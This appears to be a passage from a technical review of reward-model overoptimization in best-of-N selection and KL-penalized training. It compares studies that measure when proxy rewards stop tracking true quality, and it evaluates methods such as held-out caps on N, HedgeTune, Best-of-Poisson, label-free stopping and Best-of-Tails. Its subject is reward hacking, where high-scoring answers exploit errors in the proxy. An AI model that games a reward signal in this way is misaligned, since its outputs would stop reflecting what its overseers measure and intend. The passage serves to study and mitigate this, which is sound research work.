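Tail excess had an AUC about 0.01 higher than rank accuracy, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.003 to 0.042, so it could easily be zero. The nine cases in one group and 121 in the other form 1,089 pairs. Tail excess misordered about 19 of them and rank accuracy about 30.

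On this benchmark, rank accuracy would have flagged nearly every failure that tail excess flagged. Gui and colleagues say so and reject the idea that average ranking quality can't predict such failures in practice. But rank accuracy doesn't indicate the N at which accuracy starts to fall, whereas the calibration curve determines the whole best-of-N curve. The benchmark is also a weak test of which measure detects more, because its worst failures were visible throughout the ranking and the two measures disagreed too rarely.

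The third row is relevant to measurements like those of Kwa and colleagues. The spread of the top proxy scores is calculated without gold grades, and it did no better than chance.

### A failure that depended on the input format

Gui and colleagues also built a pool with many more answers per prompt. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition and 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. Four open reward models scored every answer twice, once with the problem and once without it, which made 16 conditions across the two problem sets.

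Accuracy showed no statistically supported decline up to N = 256 in any of the eight conditions that included the question. One of the other eight conditions did show such a decline. When the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 reward model saw only the answers to the competition problems, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points.

This effect could come from missing information, since an answer is hard to judge without its question. It could also come from the layout, because removing the question moved the answer into the user's message, where the question normally goes. To separate the two explanations, Gui and colleagues restored the usual layout and replaced the question with either the words "Question omitted" or a question from a different problem. They ran these controls on Tulu and on a Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters.

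| Reward model and input | Rank accuracy | Tail excess of the top 1%, percentage points | Best N | Loss by N = 256, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with question | 0.741 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Tulu, answer only | 0.581 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Tulu, question omitted | 0.698 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Tulu, wrong question | 0.613 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
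| Skywork, with question | 0.812 | +8.4 | 256 | None |
| Skywork, answer only | 0.799 | +10.1 | 256 | None |
| Skywork, question omitted | 0.792 | +8.9 | 256 | None |
| Skywork, wrong question | 0.639 | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 (−0.3 to 4.8) |

With the usual layout, Tulu's top-ranked answers were better than average even when it scored them without the question. Missing information therefore can't explain the failure by itself, and the unusual layout is a likely cause. Skywork ranked answers almost as well without the question as with it. A developer who gives a reward model answers in the wrong layout could cause overoptimization that the same model doesn't show with the right one.

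This pool offers some evidence that rank accuracy can fail to reflect what happens among the highest-scoring answers. On the grade-school problems, Tulu's rank accuracy without the question was even lower, at 0.569, yet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points after its peak, well within the noise. Similar rank accuracy led to different results at large N, perhaps partly because easier problems have fewer wrong answers that a bad ranking could put first.

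The failure also extended below the extreme tail. Across all values of N considered, accuracy peaked at N = 3, which corresponds to a turn in the calibration curve near the 75th percentile.

The gold grades may also have contributed. The checker looks for a final answer in a marked box and compares it with the solution. In the failing condition, Tulu's top 1% of answers were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the rest to contain a box. With the question included, they were 8.4 percentage points more likely to contain one. Some of the change in measured quality may therefore come from whether Tulu gives high scores to answers in the format the checker needs. In the failing condition, the top 1% of answers were slightly shorter than the rest, so a tendency to score longer answers higher doesn't explain the failure.

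### How widely correct and wrong answers spread

Yano and colleagues tested their theory of competing tails on public data that covers 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model and has 10,000 answers to each problem. They scored the answers with six recent reward models. The problems came from mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming.

For normal scores, the theory predicts four patterns, depending on which group has the higher mean and which has the wider spread. Yano and colleagues report how often the individual problems met the conditions for two of them, and the other two shares follow by subtraction:

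| Higher mean | Wider spread | Predicted best-of-N accuracy as N grows | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises | 18% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls | 10% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises | 1% |

The 71% is the share of cases in which accuracy would eventually fall if the scores were normal, not a count of observed declines, and the fall can come at an N too large to matter. Yano and colleagues also give means and variances for 18 combinations of a reward model and a set of answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For nine of those 16, the paper's crossover formula gives an N below 300. For the other seven, it gives values from about 25,000 to numbers with hundreds of digits, because the two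 variances are nearly equal.

The variances are also only an indirect guide to the upper tail. Most of the reward models, like RAMO, gave left-skewed scores to Llama-3-8B's answers, so very low scores account for part of the variance. But for answers by an older model, Pythia-12B, four of the six reward models gave wrong answers scores with a longer tail on the high side than on the low side. Pythia-12B's wrong answers could therefore be more dangerous than the nearly equal variances suggest.

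The accuracy Yano and colleagues measured is more reassuring than the 71%. The table shows it for four of the reward models, over all problems and over the problems where they observed reward hacking (a fall in accuracy at large N).

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Problems with hacking, N = 32 | Problems with hacking, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
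| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192 for all four, because gains on some problems outweighed large losses on others. Skywork-Qwen3-4B had the mildest losses. It was also the only one of the six reward models whose scores varied more among correct answers than among incorrect ones on any of the three sets of answers, which happened on two of them. This agrees with the theory, but it is a single case.

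The last column probably exaggerates the losses. At N = 8,192, more than half of the simulated draws from a pool of 10,000 include the pool's highest-scoring answer, so the result for each problem depends heavily on whether that answer is correct. Problems where it happened to be wrong are more likely to enter the hacking group. A new pool of answers to the same problems would probably show a smaller decline.

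### Heavy tails made by transforming the scores

Real reward scores have mostly looked light-tailed, so one way to study heavy tails is to create them. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy. A stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. Before training, they raised each proxy score to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. The higher powers turned scores that looked close to normally distributed into ones with far more extreme values.

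With an ordinary KL penalty and transformed scores, the gold score rose at first and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, while the proxy score generally kept climbing. The two scores clearly diverged only for powers above 1. With a Rényi penalty, which more heavily penalizes making any answer many times likelier than before, the gold score leveled off instead of collapsing. The same contrast appeared with heavy-tailed noise added to the scores, and when the heavy tail came from a model exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

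The power transformation doesn't change the order of the proxy scores, so no rank-based measurement on the starting model could have distinguished the runs that collapsed from the one that didn't.

The transformation changes how strongly training favors the highest scores. With a power of 8, a score of 1 stays at 1 and a score of 2 becomes 256. At the ideal optimum with the penalty strength of 1 used here, the better-scoring answer's probability relative to the other's would rise by a factor of e before the transformation and e^255 after it. Training may therefore have pushed the model much further up the same ranking, into a region where the proxy is unreliable. The paper gives a different but compatible explanation, that rare extreme scores dominate the updates and cause abrupt local changes, which add little to KL because KL is an average.

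The experiment supports the theory that heavy-tailed rewards are dangerous under a KL penalty, but it isn't evidence that real reward models have heavy tails. The gold grader is a small reward model, and each measurement used only 128 prompts.

### Accuracy among strong answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether overoptimization comes from reward errors among the best answers. Their proxy was a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria written for one prompt, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer met. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt, then compared pairs of answers from stronger models and added criteria that distinguished them. The pairs were either good (from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) or great (from Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the final rubrics used great answers from a wider range of models.

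They checked each version on 1,000 prompts, using pairs of strong answers from Qwen3-8B and pairs of weaker answers from its base model, with GPT-4.1's preference as the ground truth. They also trained the base model on each version and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to Qwen3-8B's.

| Rubric | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weaker pairs | Win rate after training, health | Win rate after training, finance |
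|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

All versions were much less accurate on strong answers. Ties counted as errors, and two strong answers often meet the same criteria, so the figures below 50% don't mean that the rubrics gave worse answers higher scores.

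The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. The great pair gave higher accuracy on strong answers and slightly lower accuracy on weaker ones, and training on it worked better in both fields, as expected if accuracy near the top matters most. The last two rows fit this explanation less well, because the diverse rubrics gave the best trained models even though their accuracy on strong answers was 1.3 points lower than that of the rubrics above them. With 1,000 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 1.3-point gap may be noise.

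In longer training runs, models trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the diverse rubrics also overoptimized, but their decline began much later.

"Strong" refers to the model that wrote the answers, not to their proxy scores. The test measures how well a rubric separates good answers from one another, but best-of-N selects whichever answer the rubric scores highest, which may be a bad answer that it overrates. A rubric could do well on the strong pairs and still reward an exploit that neither Qwen model's answers contain.

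GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained models, so some of the improvement could reflect its own preferences. This is less of a concern on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria from human experts. Training with the initial rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 0.300, and training with the diverse ones gave 0.351.

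## Can a tail estimate set a safe limit on optimization?

A developer who has gold scores for a proxy's top-ranked answers can use them to limit N, the number of samples drawn, and such limits have worked on new prompts within the range of N tested. Methods for limiting optimization either cap N or favor the top-scoring samples less strongly. Some of them need gold scores, while others use only proxy scores, which takes less work but makes them harder to trust.

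### A cap tested on held-out prompts

Gui and colleagues turned their tail measurements into a cap on N. They used the same two halves of the prompts as when they compared tail excess with rank accuracy, with the same mix of language models in each half:

1. On the first half, compute the tail excess of the top four answers.
2. If it is negative, choose the N with the highest accuracy on that half, from 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32. Otherwise keep N = 32.
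3. Compare accuracy at the chosen N with best-of-32 on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

With 512 prompts and 32 answers to each, each half requires about 8,200 gold grades.

They compared the cap with soft best-of-N, which draws all N answers but picks one at random, favoring high scores. In their version, the probability of picking an answer at proxy quantile u is proportional to e^(λu), where λ is a sharpness setting, not the tail dependence coefficient. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-N. They chose λ on the first half of the prompts too. The table shows gains over best-of-32 in percentage points of accuracy, with 95% intervals.

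| Combinations of reward model and task | Cap | Soft best-of-N | Cap minus soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.36) |
| Six with negative tail excess | 9.24 (5.19 to 13.83) | 9.16 (5.11 to 13.39) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.20) |

Six gains of 9.24 points average 0.85 points over 65 combinations, so essentially all of the cap's benefit came from the six failures on Python programs. Soft best-of-N did nearly as well on those six but lost about 0.2 points on average on the other 59. One possible reason is that even at the largest λ allowed, 64, it picks the top answer of 32 only about 87% of the time.

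The two methods perform alike because they weight high-scoring samples in nearly the same way. In a large pool, best-of-N weights quantile u by u^(N−1), which near the top is almost proportional to e^((N−1)u). Soft selection with λ = 8 therefore resembles best-of-N with N around 8. The practical difference is that a cap of 2 needs only 2 of the 32 samples, while soft selection needs all of them.

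After correcting for multiple tests, the gain was statistically significant for four of the six reward models: Eurus-7B (5.9 points), Nemotron-340B (7.6), Starling-7B (16.5) and InternLM2-7B (17.1). For the last three, the gain equals the entire loss between N = 1 and N = 32. This suggests that the procedure chose N = 1, which means not using the reward model.

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the combinations as independent, even though the six failing reward models all scored the same programs. The 9.24 may also be slightly too high, because Gui and colleagues selected those six using all the prompts, including the test halves.

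The trigger can also miss a decline confined to the top answer, because the tail excess of the top four may still be positive. A developer could instead choose the best N on the first half whatever the sign of the tail excess, but this might mean reacting to noise more often.

### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues find the best N by solving an equation. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores, replaces the proxy scores with quantiles, and looks for the N at which the slope of the best-of-N curve is zero:

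∫ Q(u) · (1 + N·log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The factor 1 + N·log u is positive above the quantile e^(−1/N), which is roughly 1 − 1/N, and negative below it, so the equation balances gold scores above that quantile against those below it.

For the earlier proxy, which ranks answers perfectly except that it puts the worst ones in its top 1%, the solution is about N = 9.5. This is far below N = 99, where the 99th percentile matters most. The tenth draw adds only about 0.009 to the winner's gold quantile through better ranking, and it has a 1% chance of landing in the bad region and losing about 0.9, which cancels the gain.

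HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, where increasing λ helps as long as proxy quantile and gold score are positively correlated among the selected answers.

It can also tune Best-of-Poisson, a method that Khalaf and colleagues introduce. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and uses the result as N in best-of-N. Developers can vary μ continuously. If the proxy scores are quantiles, the selected answers have almost the same distribution as under the KL-penalized optimum. At equal average proxy score, the two differ in KL by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore try many penalty strengths without training a model for each.

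Solving for a zero slope is safe only if the curve has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues rely on their theorem that the curve has at most one turning point, but the theorem fails for some calibration curves, as shown earlier. Even a single turning point can be a minimum, which they call "reward grokking", and solving for a zero slope would then give the worst N. Computing the whole best-of-N curve from the same data and taking its highest point avoids both problems.

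In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the gold score equal to the proxy score except at the top, where the gold score fell as the proxy score rose. When this decline affected the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-N had an expected gold score about 10% higher than plain best-of-N from N ≈ 50 upward. The test did not cap N for plain best-of-N, so a smaller N might have achieved much of the same gain.

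They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-N reached the peak and avoided the decline. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0. The main text plots these results but gives no numerical gains or intervals.

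Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that needing gold scores is a main limitation, but they say that the calibration happens only once and that a stronger reward model or a language-model judge can supply the scores. If that judge shares the proxy's errors, however, the calibration will set the limit too high.

### Stopping without gold labels

Yano and colleagues avoid gold scores altogether by guessing which answers are correct from the shape of the proxy scores. Their rule works on one problem at a time, while sampling is under way:

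1. After t answers, fit a mixture of two normal distributions to their proxy scores.
2. Treat the component with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
3. If the lower component has the wider spread, compute the crossover N* from the two means and standard deviations.
4. Stop if t is at least 32 and N* is no larger than t. Otherwise keep sampling up to the planned N.
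5. Return the highest-scoring answer so far.

The table compares the rule with plain best-of-N at a planned N of 8,192. "Problems with hacking" are those where accuracy fell at large N. The fourth column shows what share of the accuracy lost between N = 32 and N = 8,192 the rule recovered.

| Reward model | Change in accuracy, all problems (points) | Change, problems with hacking (points) | Share of loss recovered | Cost saved |
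|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | −0.02 | +4.3 | 35% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | +0.05 | +2.1 | 29% | 21.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | −0.08 | +3.7 | 34% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RB2 | +0.69 | +5.9 | 44% | 32.0% |

The rule saved a fifth to a third of the compute with almost no change in overall accuracy, but it prevented less than half of the damage on the problems it was meant to protect. At a planned N of 512, it lowered overall accuracy for all four reward models by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Yano and colleagues give no intervals for these figures. They also compared the rule with five variants of an earlier stopping method at equal compute. The rule was slightly less accurate than the best variant at 32 and 64 samples, but more accurate than all five at 1,024, with 33.9% against at most 32.2%.

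The rule fails if the component with the higher mean consists of wrong answers. Yano and colleagues reply that this is rare, occurring in 11.1% of cases. In 1.4% of all cases, wrong answers had the higher mean and correct answers had the wider spread, so the rule could stop before a late recovery. Applying the rule only when the two means differ by at least 1 point would cut this to 0.4%, but would also reduce the share of cases in which stopping can help from 70.8% to 57.2%.

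In the remaining cases, nearly 10%, wrong answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread. The rule never stops when the higher component is also the wider one. Plain best-of-N gets steadily worse as N grows in these cases, so they are where a limit is most needed. Yano and colleagues consider the failure to stop harmless because the result is the same as plain best-of-N.

The rule also would not have prevented the losses that Gui and colleagues measured on code, because they had all occurred by N = 32, the earliest point at which the rule can stop.

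The two components also need not correspond to correct and wrong answers. When Skywork-Qwen3-8B scored Pythia-12B's answers to competition mathematics problems, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for 41% of the sets of correct answers but only 9% of the sets of wrong answers. Many reward scores are skewed to the left, and fitting two normal curves to a single left-skewed group tends to produce a narrow curve at higher scores and a wide one at lower scores. This pattern triggers stopping even if every answer is correct. Yano and colleagues say that scores far from normal, or without two separate groups, need further study.

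### Choosing between bold and cautious selection

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust how sharply to select for each prompt instead of limiting N. They divide the proxy scores by the maximum possible reward, so that they lie between 0 and 1. They then apply a Hill-type estimate to the gaps below 1:

κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ log((1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_(i))), for i from 1 to K,

where r_(1) is the highest score and K is about √N. The estimate sets a parameter α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant, and an answer with score r is selected with probability proportional to

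[1 + (α − 1)·r/τ]^(1/(α−1)),

where τ is a temperature. As α approaches 1, this becomes e^(r/τ), the bold rule of soft best-of-N. At α = 2 it becomes 1 + r/τ, a cautious rule that favors high scores only slightly.

Suppose the top four scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. With K = 3, κ̂ is 0.79, and with κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.89. At τ = 0.1, the bold rule makes the top answer 4.5 times as likely as the fourth, and the cautious rule makes it 1.17 times as likely. Best-of-Tails makes it 1.19 times as likely, which is close to the cautious rule.

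Hsu and colleagues call a tail heavy when many scores lie close to the maximum. Their κ is −ξ, where ξ is the shape parameter of a generalised Pareto fit, so a large κ means that the tail ends abruptly rather than following a power law. If extreme scores are very rare, κ is small and the method applies strong selection. But errors that are heavy-tailed in the usual sense also produce rare, extreme scores, and these errors make selection fail in the theorems about overoptimization.

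The Best-of-Tails experiments covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using three language models and four reward models, with N up to 1,024. Accuracy tended to rise and then fall with plain and soft best-of-N, and it leveled off early with the cautious rule. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the cautious rule and avoided the decline. The pattern was similar on the general instructions in AlpacaFarm, where AlpacaRM was the gold grader. As with HedgeTune, the main results are plotted as curves, with no numbers for the gains and no intervals.

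Hsu and colleagues list several limitations of their method. The estimate is noisy when N is below 50, scores that form several groups can distort it, and the formula for α is a heuristic. The settings κ₀ and K also need validation, which in practice may require some gold scores.

### Which assumptions are easier to check?

| Method | Gold scores | Main assumption | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
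| Held-out cap | Needed for a sample of prompts | New prompts and answers resemble the graded ones | One N for each task and reward model |
| HedgeTune | Needed for a sample of answers | The best-of-N curve has a single peak | N, λ or μ |
| Label-free stopping | Not needed | Scores form two normal groups, and the higher one is correct | When to stop on each problem |
| Best-of-Tails | Not needed for each prompt; useful for tuning | Many scores near the maximum call for caution | How sharply to select for each prompt |

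A developer can check the first two assumptions with the gold scores that the methods already require. The other two are about how proxy scores relate to quality, which a developer cannot learn from the proxy scores alone.

The two label-free methods also need differently shaped score distributions. Yano and colleagues' method needs scores that form two distinct groups, which can distort the estimate that Hsu and colleagues use. Yano and colleagues also object to judging risk from the tail of all scores together, because best-of-N can keep improving under a heavy tail if correct answers dominate it. But their own rule relies on an assumption to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

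The evidence favors using gold scores. In tests by Gui and colleagues, the spread of the top proxy scores did no better than chance at predicting where a cap would help (AUC 0.355). Those tests did not directly evaluate either label-free method, and both methods use more of the score distribution. Gui and colleagues did not compare their cap with Best-of-Tails because the benchmark's scores have no known maximum to divide by. They describe the two approaches as complementary, since Best-of-Tails can run without graded answers.

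### Larger budgets and trained models

None of these methods guarantees safety at values of N above those the data cover. When the held-out procedure leaves N at 32, the data show no reason to lower it, but N = 64 is still untested.

Gui and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of further optimization by plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. If error is independent of quality, a curve that keeps getting steeper suggests that quality will keep improving, a straight line suggests a plateau, and a flattening curve suggests an eventual return to average quality. This method still extrapolates from the observed part of the tail, so it could miss a rare heavy-tailed component further out. They did not try it on the benchmark, which has only 32 answers per prompt.

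The limits do not carry over to a model trained against the reward either. Best-of-Poisson comes closest, because it nearly matches the ideal result of KL-penalized training. But the match holds for proxy scores converted to quantiles, and developers usually train on raw scores. Real training can also change which kinds of answers reach a given score.

Hsu and colleagues propose training a model to imitate the answers that Best-of-Tails selects, to avoid drawing many samples. A developer who then ran best-of-N on the new model would need to grade a fresh set of its answers before choosing N.
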